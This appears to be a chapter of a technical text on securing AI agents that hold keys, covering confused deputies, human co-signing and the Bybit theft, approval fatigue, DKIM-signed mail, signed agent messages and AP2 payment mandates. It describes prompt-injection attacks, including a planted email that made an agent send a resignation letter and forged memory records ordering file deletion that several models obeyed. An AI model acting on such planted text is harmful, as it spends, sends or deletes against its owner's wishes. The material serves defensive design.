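Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler was to combine the name of a file with the permission to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defends that idea in general. In many systems, one party names a resource and another supplies the permission, which makes it easy to pair a name with the wrong permission.

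A program that holds capabilities must still remember what each one is for. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys on a ring, and warn that a program that tries every key until one opens the door risks becoming a confused deputy.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, studied the limits of this protection mathematically. They modeled a small programming language in which an attacker's code interacts with trusted code. Let F(a, r) be the final content of a protected memory location r after the attacker runs code a. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every a and r, at least one of these conditions holds:

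- F(a, r) = F(a′, r) for any other attacker code a′, so the attacker has no influence over r.
- The attacker could have written F(a, r) to r directly, so the attacker did not need a deputy.

Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as the user of Hardy's compiler did. But Rajani and colleagues found attacks that capabilities do not prevent. In one example, trusted code copies a value from the attacker into a protected location. In another, trusted code writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls. In both cases the trusted code already has the capability and uses it where the programmer intended, and the attacker influences only the value written.

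They proved that capabilities do prevent all such attacks if the trusted code starts without access to any location the attacker wants to change, either in its own instructions or through memory. They call this restriction extremely strong, and it rules out most useful deputies, including an agent that holds a payment key.

In an agent's wallet, an invoice that sets the payment amount resembles the copied value, and an email that influences which of several keys the agent uses resembles the true-or-false setting. An attacker who can steer the choice of key may be able to use every key the agent holds.

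The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Miller and colleagues promise protection against an attacker who names a forbidden resource, and Rajani and colleagues confirm that protection. The rest of the dispute depends on what counts as a confused deputy. The mathematical definition covers almost any outside influence on a protected location, including legitimate influence, such as the effect of a customer's program on a compiler's bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers "endorse" particular code, which exempts it from the definition. A person must decide which influences are acceptable, and the proof does not check that decision.

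Their alternative to capabilities is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the sources that influenced it. The system refuses to write a value to a protected location if an untrusted source influenced that value. The full version also tracks influence through conditions such as the true-or-false setting. It prevents every attack under the definition without restricting how people write programs, but it adds work while the program runs.

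Full tracking, applied strictly to an agent, would force the system to refuse every payment after the model had read a stranger's email, which is also the drawback of the rule from Willison and Bista. An owner who allows those payments up to $200 a day is in effect endorsing a limited amount of outside influence.

Other designs give the model less choice over which authority it uses. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) points out that checking only whether a program holds a token does not connect the token's use to the request behind it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tries to make that connection by attaching a purpose to each capability and having software outside the model check it.

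A wallet could apply the same idea before the agent reads anything. When the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill, ordinary software could give the agent a single key that can pay only the electricity company, up to a set limit, and expires in an hour. A hostile email could not make the agent use a different key, because the agent would not have one. The email could still lead the agent to pay the wrong amount, up to the limit.

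## Human co-signing and the Bybit theft of 2025

Limits on a key cannot cover every case, so an owner may want a person to review a payment that is unusually large or goes to a new recipient. With human co-signing, a person must either approve a request before it is signed with the agent's key or add a second signature before the agent's signature takes effect.

### Prompts, second keys and thresholds

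The simplest version is an approval prompt, where the agent's software pauses, shows the proposed action and waits for a person to click. The person holds no key, and the click only lets the software continue. An attacker who controls the machine can fake the click or remove the pause.

A second key is harder to bypass. A wallet might require two signatures on a payment, one from the agent's key and one from a key on the owner's phone. Someone who takes over the agent's machine can then produce only one of them.

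A threshold scheme extends this to a group of n people or devices that hold keys, where any k of them can authorize a payment. If two of three keys are required, a company can lose one and still reach its money, while a thief needs two. In a multisignature wallet, a program on the blockchain counts the separate signatures. In multi-party computation, each device holds a share of a single key, and any k devices can together compute one signature without assembling the key.

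| Arrangement | What an attacker on the agent's machine can do alone | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt on the same machine | Approve any request | Nothing |
| Second key on a person's phone | Submit requests, and describe them falsely if the machine supplies the description | The person's signature |
| Threshold of k keys, one of them the agent's | The same | Signatures from k − 1 other holders |

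*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two conditions for treating an approval as a genuine second factor. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must specify exactly what is being approved. Second keys and signing thresholds can meet the first condition. Bybit's system also met the first condition but failed the second, which is why the exchange lost about $1.5 billion.

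### Three signatures on a disguised transaction

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. It kept a large store of ether (ETH) in a multisignature wallet that required signatures from three of six authorized signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The signers kept their keys on small devices called hardware wallets. They prepared and viewed transactions on Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company.

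No AI agent took part in the Bybit theft. Bybit had an AI-based system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, but people made the signing decisions.

1. On February 4, 2025, attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop, according to Safe's preliminary findings, which heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* summarizes.
2. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts, and altered the website's code. It kept working normally except when Bybit's signers used the targeted wallets.
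3. On February 21, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The website showed the transfer they expected but sent different content to their hardware wallets.
4. All three signed. The content they had signed replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers had written, and the attackers emptied the wallet.

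The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at about $1.46 billion, which made the theft the largest on record in cryptocurrency.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) uses the altered code to explain how it could deceive several signers in turn. After a signer approved the attackers' content, the code put the original transfer back into the shared record, next to a signature that did not match it. Safe's server accepted the mismatch, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. Zhou's account fits this. CertiK reports that he signed last, saw the correct details on the genuine website, and did not check the data on his hardware wallet. The research firm Four Pillars quotes him as saying that the device showed only "a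 lot of code".

As at Adobe, the hardware protected the keys and the attackers forged no signatures. A limit on transfer amounts might not have prevented the theft either, because the signed transaction itself moved no tokens and only changed who controlled the wallet.

Some early accounts, such as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, attributed the false display to malware on the signers' devices. The next day, an interim forensic report by the security company Sygnia traced the attack to the Safe developer's machine, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). But attackers can also falsify the display on signers' devices. According to CertiK, in the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, malware on developers' devices showed them legitimate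 transactions while sending malicious ones to their hardware wallets.

### What Safe and Bybit changed

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that Safe had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe's server now rejects a proposal if the signature does not match the transaction. That check would have caught the mismatched record, but attackers who control the website's code can still change what the page displays.

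Bybit completed nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). The new measures include multi-party computation, hardware security modules and supervision of the whole authorization process by security experts. The first two mainly protect keys, but nobody had stolen Bybit's keys. Supervision addresses what went wrong more directly, provided the supervisors check each transaction somewhere other than the signers' website.

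Trail of Bits also recommends limiting where funds can go and using a time lock to delay large transfers. The delay would help if someone used it to examine the pending transaction with an independent tool.

### How much another signer adds

Suppose each reviewer passes a bad request with probability 0.1. If two reviewers judge independently, the chance that both pass it is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Two people who trust the same false display are not independent. If the display convinces the first, it will probably convince the second, and the pair may do no better than one person. To see the effect, suppose attackers can falsify the shared display in a fraction f of attacks, and that everyone who sees a false display approves. The chance that k reviewers all pass a bad request is then

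f + (1 − f) × 0.1^k.

With f = 0.05, one reviewer passes 14.5% of bad requests, two together pass about 6%, and three pass about 5.1%. Adding more signers cannot bring the figure below 5%, but giving one of them a separate, trustworthy display would.

Spare signers can also help the attacker. If each reviewer independently has a 0.1 probability of approving a bad request, a company that sends the request to three reviewers and needs all three approvals will pass it with probability 0.001. If the company sends it to six and accepts any three approvals, the probability is about 0.016, or 16 times as high. The larger group protects against lost keys and absent colleagues, but a company that uses one should let a single objection halt the payment.

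An agent can play the same role as Safe's website did at Bybit. It prepares the transaction, explains it and passes it on for signature, so an attacker who controls the agent may control both the transaction and its explanation. The attack may also be easier, because Bybit's attackers had to break into a supplier, whereas a hostile email might be enough to make an agent submit a bad payment with a reassuring description.

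### Showing signers what they sign

Bybit's signers saw false information on a readable display and could not interpret the display on a separate device. Approving content without being able to read it is called blind signing. Ethereum's EIP-712 standard lets a wallet show the named fields of a message instead of a string of bytes, and some hardware wallets support it.

The standard helps less when one field contains instructions for another program. Rivas and colleagues compared how a wallet would display a normal Bybit transfer and the attackers' version. The fields differed slightly, but the nested instructions were unreadable in both. The most important difference was a field that changed from 0 to 1, which let outside code run with the wallet's authority. Even a careful signer might have accepted this, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

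They suggest a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers. Such a wallet would have had no function that let outside code replace its program. Like a scoped key, it would limit the possible actions, which would also make transactions easier to display and leave the signer less to interpret. For complicated wallets, Trail of Bits recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. Matching hashes show that both devices have the same transaction, but the signer still has to read it on the separate computer to know what it does.

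For agents, *Approve What, Exactly?* presents a prototype called Agent Step-Up, which puts a gateway between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent requests an action, such as a payment.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard record of its effect and stores it.
3. The gateway creates the approval card from that record, without using the agent's description.
4. The user's phone signs a hash of the record with a passkey, a signing key kept on the phone.
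5. The gateway carries out the stored record and nothing else.

Suppose a prompt-injected agent requests a payment of $4,900 to a stranger and calls it "the $49 electricity bill". If the phone displayed the agent's words, the user would approve a false description, even on a secure phone. The gateway's card would instead show $4,900 and the stranger's account. If the agent changed the amount after the approval, the gateway would ignore the change. The gateway has to be trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled it could falsify the card.

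Even an exact display may leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to put the full invoice data in a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The file name and recipient are correct, but the problem lies in how the agent built the file several steps earlier.

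They compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

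Reviewers who had more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused a few more legitimate ones. It is uncertain whether the summary helped more than the log, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The summary also relies on software that tracks where files came from. In a separate test, that software caught 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no help with the ones it missed.

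### How people review agents' requests

The reviewers in that experiment expected to judge requests, and every second request they saw was bad. Owners of real agents see mostly harmless requests while trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

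In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

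The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even a much better rate would be poor protection for a signing key. If three independent co-signers each passed 86.4% of bad requests, as these testers did, all three would pass

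0.864³ ≈ 0.645,

or nearly two thirds.

Other experiments found more refusals. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and took about eight seconds per prompt.

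| Experiment | Frequency of bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summarized history | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may check requests more carefully when bad ones are common. An owner whose agent is attacked once a year is closer to the first row. The type of request also matters. Of Yan's 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport without being asked to, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

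Warnings help people somewhat in noticing when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the experimenters had compromised, and later asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Of those who saw a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem, compared with 25.0% of those who were interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks, found that they were often highly confident while missing an agent's hidden errors.

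Time is the other constraint. At 15 seconds each, 200 requests a day take

200 × 15 = 3,000 seconds,

or 50 minutes. At the 33.2 seconds that reviewers took with the summarized history, the same requests would take almost two hours.

Many users turn the prompts off to avoid the work. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of the reports, and the prompt had not shown what the command would do in 31.

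### Reducing what people have to review

These results are evidence against asking people to approve everything. Co-signing can still work when requests are few, readable and shown independently of the agent. Some evidence suggests that people engage with larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, not because they were concerned about safety, but the rejections show that they were not approving plans automatically.

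A second model can handle most of the routine reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval, which is three hours of work at 15 seconds each. The second model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so only three reached a person. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewing model into approving commands, so this kind of review does not replace a limit on the key.

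An owner also cannot assume that a person will catch what the model misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, leaving 116. People would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been independent of the model's, but they caught only six. Some commands evidently looked harmless to both, and adding the human reviewers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

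Fewer prompts do not guarantee better attention either. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting, and so received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw and the experimenter did not assign everyone at random. The rule-setters may have approved more because they felt protected by their rules, although most had chosen "ask me" for nearly every category, which left the decision for later.

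Repeated approvals are also a bad basis for relaxing the rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve requests out of habit or fatigue, so a system that learned permissions from those approvals could wrongly treat them as signs of trust.

An owner could apply these findings to the wallet with a $200 daily limit. Payments within the limit would need only the agent's key. Larger ones, perhaps three a day, would also need a signature from the owner's phone, on a card that a separate gateway had generated from the actual payment. At 33 seconds each, these would take the owner less than two minutes a day. Unanswered requests would fail, as in the keystore experiment. The owner would still need to know whether the company owed the recipient that money, which might mean checking a contract or calling a supplier.

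## Signed email and signed messages between agents

Company mail servers usually sign outgoing messages automatically, so an agent that can send mail from a company account can also get the company's signature on that mail. Few owners would want to approve every email their agent sends, and most never see the signatures.

### What a DKIM signature covers

The usual system for signing email is DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a public key in the internet's directory of domain names, and the domain's mail server holds the signing key. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the procedure:

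1. The mail server hashes the body of the message.
2. It writes a new header containing that hash, the name of the signing domain and a list of the other headers it will sign.
3. It hashes the listed headers together with the new one, and signs the result.
4. The recipient's server fetches the public key from the domain, repeats the hashing and checks the signature.

The list of signed header lines must include the From line, and the standard advises adding other lines that readers see, such as the subject and date. The signature covers the whole body unless the signer sets a length limit, which lets others add text at the end. It does not cover the envelope, the separate delivery instructions that mail servers use to route the message.

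A domain that signs a message with DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) claims "some responsibility" for it. Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker (2009) explain in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* that DKIM authenticates the operator of the mail system and not the author, so people can still write anonymously. Older systems such as OpenPGP tie a signature to an individual's address. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations* (Hansen, Siegel and colleagues, 2010), a DKIM signature shows that the domain's name is on the message legitimately, but not whether anyone should believe the content, even when the signing domain matches the From address.

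The signature therefore does not show whether a person chose the words. Recipients could still usually assume the account's user had written the message, because an outsider needed the user's password or computer to send one.

### An agent with access to a mailbox

That assumption fails when an outsider can steer the user's agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a language model to find prompt injections that worked, and one of the model's attacks placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

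OpenAI does not discuss signatures, but a company server that signs outgoing mail would have signed the resignation too. Key isolation would not have helped, because employees and their agents normally have no access to a DKIM key. The agent would not have needed a signing tool, since sending the message would have been enough to get it signed.

An attacker could steer a supplier's agent into telling a customer to pay future invoices into a new bank account. Fraudsters often send such messages from a look-alike domain, which DKIM helps mail filters distinguish from the real one. A message from the supplier's own agent would come from the real domain and pass the DKIM check. If the customer replied to ask whether the change was genuine, the same agent might answer, so it would be safer to call the supplier on a number the customer already had.

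OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending email. A user who saw the full text would probably have noticed a resignation letter, but a changed account number in an otherwise routine email is easier to miss.

A company can also make agent-written mail recognizable by signing it under a separate subdomain, such as agent.example.com, much as GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its own commits. The 2010 guide recommends using different subdomains for different kinds of mail, such as transaction.example.com and newsletter.example.com, so that recipients can trust them to different degrees. A customer might accept meeting times from the agent subdomain but not payment details. The guide warns against using too many subdomains, because a recipient may look only at the last part of the name.

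DKIM also has an optional field that identifies the user or agent behind a message in a code the signer chooses. Outsiders cannot rely on its meaning, but Hansen and colleagues suggest that a signer could use it to record how the user was connected when sending the message. A company could also use it to mark messages sent by an agent, which would help its staff trace a disputed email.

### The security alert that Google signed

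In April 2025, attackers got Google to sign a phishing email without steering a language model. Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, received an email about a supposed subpoena for the contents of his Google account. According to Android Authority's *PSA* (2025), it came from no-reply@accounts.google.com with a valid signature from accounts.google.com, and Gmail showed no warning. TechRadar's *Beware, hackers can apparently now send phishing emails from “no-reply@google.com”* also describes how the attackers got their text signed:

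1. They created a Google account at a domain of their own.
2. They created an OAuth app, a program that can ask for access to people's Google accounts, and entered the entire phishing message as its name.
3. They gave the app access to their own account.
4. Google automatically sent that account a security alert containing the app's name, and signed the alert.

The attackers then forwarded the alert to their victims. The signature stayed valid because forwarding changed the envelope but not the signed text.

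Google's alert system was a signing oracle because an ordinary program copied text from a form into an email that Google signed. Google closed Johnson's bug report as intended behavior, then changed its mind and agreed to a fix. The first response has some logic, since the alert was correct that an app with that name had gained access to an account. But a reader could not tell which words in the email were Google's and which were the attackers'.

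This oracle was more limited than an agent with a mailbox. The attackers controlled only part of the message, and text at the bottom still referred to their own email address. Google sent the alert only to them, so they had to forward it, and Gmail's message details named privateemail.com as the sending service. A steered agent can write the whole message and send it directly to the victim, without leaving these clues. The form is also easier to fix, because Google could restrict app names to a short line of plain text, while an agent that writes letters needs to write paragraphs.

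### Testing a check on signed messages

When the recipient is also an agent, software can check each message before the model reads it. *Recognition Without Enforcement* (Leong, 2026), revised in October as *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this kind of check on agents that can delete files. The agents read records from a memory that an attacker can add to. In one forged record, the attacker claimed that the agent's access had been raised and ordered it to delete everything.

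Leong placed two defenses outside the model. The first, an admission check, discards any record without a correct HMAC tag before the model sees it. Authorized programs attach these tags to the records they write. Leong calls the tags signatures, although they use a shared key and so could not prove a record's origin to an outsider. The second defense is a gate on the deletion tool, which requires a valid, unexpired token for the requested action.

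The main test consisted of 150 trials for each combination of four models and three attack channels, or 1,800 in all. With both defenses active, no attacker action was executed in any of the 12 combinations. Legitimate deletions with a valid token still worked in at least 149 of 150 trials for each model.

The zeros mostly confirm that the code worked as designed, because a model cannot act on a record it never receives. They also provide little information about Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four models, because in a separate test it never attempted a forbidden deletion, even after reading a forged record. Three GPT models attempted one at least 99% of the time in that test.

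Relying on the model to recognize forgeries would be much less safe. GPT-5.5 refused all 119 requests that used dramatic labels such as "override", but it complied in 84% of 150 trials when the request was worded as routine maintenance and claimed no special authority.

Removing the forged text does not always solve the problem either. In a simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed, and the average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. The remaining successes came from seven OpenAI models that still tried to delete files after reading only the harmless parts of the conversation.

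### When a trusted component signs the attacker's text

Suppose a company has a program that copies incoming emails into its agent's memory and tags each record. A hostile email would also get a valid tag. The admission check would correctly accept it, because the tag shows which program wrote the record, not who wrote the email.

Leong tested this situation 100 times on each of four models. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the attacker's action every time, and GPT-5-nano did so in 62% of trials. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the gate blocked every attempt because the component that signed the text could not issue tokens. With the other two models, the gate did not cover the requested action, which reached the tool in 38% of trials with one model and 100% with the other. A component that could issue tokens would presumably let the attacker through a working gate, but Leong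 did not test one.

A second experiment used real files and three models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some trials the system already held a token that allowed deletions in one folder.

| Request | Trials | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text, no token | 150 | 0 |
| Attacker's text, token for one folder, target in another folder | 36 | 0 |
| Attacker's text, token for one folder, path that leads back out of it | 36 | 0 |
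| Attacker's text, token for one folder, link in it that points outside | 36 | 0 |
| Attacker's text, token for one folder, target inside it | 42 | 31 |
| Owner's request, token for one folder, target inside it | 150 | 120 |

The token's scope held in every trial, but a simpler check of only the written path would have allowed all 34 attempts to use the link.

Within the permitted folder, the gate let through most of the attacker's requests and most of the owner's. A limit on output length had cut off many of Claude's tool calls, and with a higher limit the totals rose to 36 of 42 for the attacker and 144 of 150 for the owner. The gate had no information to distinguish the attacker's requests from the owner's, because both carried a valid tag and fell within the token's limits. A fake invoice below a wallet's spending cap gets through for the same reason.

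### What a receiving agent may infer

A valid signature identifies the sending key and shows that the text is intact. It does not turn the text into an order. The recipient's owner has to decide separately what each sender may ask for. Let P(k) be the set of actions that the recipient will perform for the holder of key k. A message m with signature s that requests action a should lead to that action only if

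Verify(k, m, s) = true and a ∈ P(k).

The owner has to write P(k) in advance and store it where no model can change it.

For example, a supplier's agent sends a signed message with an invoice for $4,900 and new bank details. The customer's policy allows the supplier's key to submit invoices but not to change where payments go. The customer's agent can record the invoice and compare it with the purchase order, while a person checks the bank details by phone. This precaution makes sense even if the customer trusts the supplier completely, because the supplier's agent may have copied the new details from a stranger's email.

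Willison and Bista's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. For signed messages, the rule should treat the signer's privileges only as an upper limit, because the signer's agent may be passing on the words of someone with fewer privileges. A signature on Grok's post would not have helped Bankrbot, which had already identified Grok's account correctly.

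| Inference from a valid signature | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| Someone or something able to use this key had exactly this text signed | Yes |
| The message is recent and intended for this recipient | Only if the signed text includes a time and a recipient, and the recipient checks both |
| The owner of the sending agent wanted to send it | No |
| Its statements are true | No |
| The recipient should do what it requests | Only if the recipient's own policy allows this key to request it |

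The check on time and recipient is easy to get wrong. Google's alert was addressed to the attackers, but it fooled people who received forwarded copies. In Leong's system, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness test because its calculated age was negative. Leong corrected the code to reject such records.

An owner could avoid the danger by leaving P(k) empty for every outside sender, but the agent would be much less useful. In another of Leong's tests, strict filtering by source reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. An attacker who can steer the sender can use anything the owner includes in P(k).

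### What current protocols specify

The DKIM documents make the limits of a signature clear, but they are written for mail filters that decide whether to deliver a message. An agent that acts on the message also needs rules about authority.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a protocol that agents from different developers use to find each other and assign tasks. Each agent publishes a card listing its skills and its web address. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards under the specification, and clients should verify any signature present. The client still needs its own policy on which signers to trust. The signature covers the card, not the tasks that agents later send each other.

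A correctly signed card can still be dangerous to read, because its text enters the client model's context. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, warns that a card's descriptions and example prompts can contain prompt injections, and advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input. It recommends signatures as a defense against forged cards. Checking a signature would let a client detect that an impostor had copied a card and changed the web address, but not that the real publisher had included hostile text.

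A2A keeps identity and authorization separate, which comes close to stating the rule for receiving agents. *A2A Protocol Security*, from the security vendor SecureW2, explains that the specification leaves each implementation to define which agents may use which skills and what actions they may trigger. It describes the recommended approach as issuing access tokens limited to particular skills. In the notation above, the protocol leaves P(k) for developers to write and supplies no default.

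Agents can also sign their requests to ordinary web services. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how to do this and warns that its tools are "not sufficient in creating an overall security story". One gap is that it provides no direct way to sign a request's content, so an application has to put a hash of the content in a header and sign that header. If an agent signs only the address of a payment service and the type of request, someone who can alter the request in transit could change the amount, and the signature would still verify.

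## Signed payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A signed payment request protects the amount only if the signature covers the amount. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the merchant signs the contents and price of each order. The user, the agent or the agent's provider then signs an approval tied to that exact order. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

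AP2 uses signed approvals called mandates. A mandate is good evidence that nobody altered a purchase after its approval, but weaker evidence that the user wanted it, because the agent has usually read the merchant's text and picked a product before anyone signs.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. One company may play several of them.

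| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Yes, AP2 expects one |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the final order and delivers it | Optional |
| Credential provider | Releases a payment token for one of the user's cards or accounts | Optional |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks the token and takes the payment | Optional |
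| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains consent | No |

Even in a role that a language model runs, ordinary deterministic code must do the checking of mandates.

The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for them. Because the approval is split in two, the companies handling the money don't have to learn what the customer bought.

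Each mandate has two forms. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as a maximum amount, a list of merchants and an expiry time. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates instead, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own key. The companies that receive the mandates check that the purchase stays within the limits and must reject any mandate containing a type of limit they don't recognize.

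A hash ties the mandates to the order. The merchant signs a record of the final cart, called the checkout, and both closed mandates contain the same value:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(signed checkout).

If someone attaches the payment mandate to a different cart, or changes the price by a cent, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails. The merchant's signature has to include some randomness, because otherwise a payment company could hash every likely cart and work out what the customer had ordered.

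This resembles the pre-commitment in the keystore experiment, but there the operator fixed the hash before the agent read any untrusted text. AP2 computes the hash after the shopping agent has read the merchant's descriptions.

According to the vendor FARIGATE, version 0.1 had intent, cart and payment mandates. The intent mandate corresponds roughly to today's open mandates, and the cart mandate to the closed checkout mandate. Papers from early 2026 use the older names, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) still does, although it tests version 0.2.

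### Who holds the signing key

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models for the user's approval. In one, the user credential model, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential with its own signing key. The trusted surface, such as a wallet app, holds the key and signs once the user agrees. Merchants trust the issuer to ensure that the trusted surface asks for consent before signing.

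In the trusted agent provider model, the company supplying the agent shows the purchase to the user on its own screen and then signs with its own key. The user has no key. This is simpler to set up, but every merchant has to decide which providers to trust. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard, requires platforms that use this model to publish at least one key in their profile.

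The provider must prevent the agent from reading the provider's key and from using it without going through the trusted surface. If the agent couldn't read the key but could bypass the trusted surface to sign with it, the provider would have built a signing oracle. If the provider used one key for all its customers, a single flaw could let attackers approve purchases in any customer's name.

An agent that buys things while the user is away has its own private key. The open mandate contains the matching public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot spend anything with it without the agent's private key.

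### Running shoes for at most $120

Suppose a user asks for "running shoes, at most $120" and stays to approve the purchase. A merchant sells one suitable pair for $79 and another for $115. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent searches the merchant's catalog and reads the product descriptions.
2. The agent chooses the $115 pair. Nobody has signed anything yet.
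3. The merchant signs a checkout for that pair at $115.
4. The agent asks the credential provider for the user's payment methods and selects a card.
5. The trusted surface shows the purchase. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the surface has both closed mandates signed.
6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own cart, and the payment processor checks the token and takes $115.
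8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

From the merchant's signature onward, the protocol protects the agent's choice from tampering, even if a misleading description led the agent to choose the $115 pair. The user can still refuse the purchase, but the screen shows suitable shoes within the budget and need not show the $79 pair.

If the user leaves, the agent chooses the shoes after the user's approval instead of before it. It first drafts limits, such as a maximum of $120, and the user approves them. Hours later, it picks a pair and signs the closed mandates itself. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, which can expose a misunderstanding but can't protect the user from text the agent reads afterwards.

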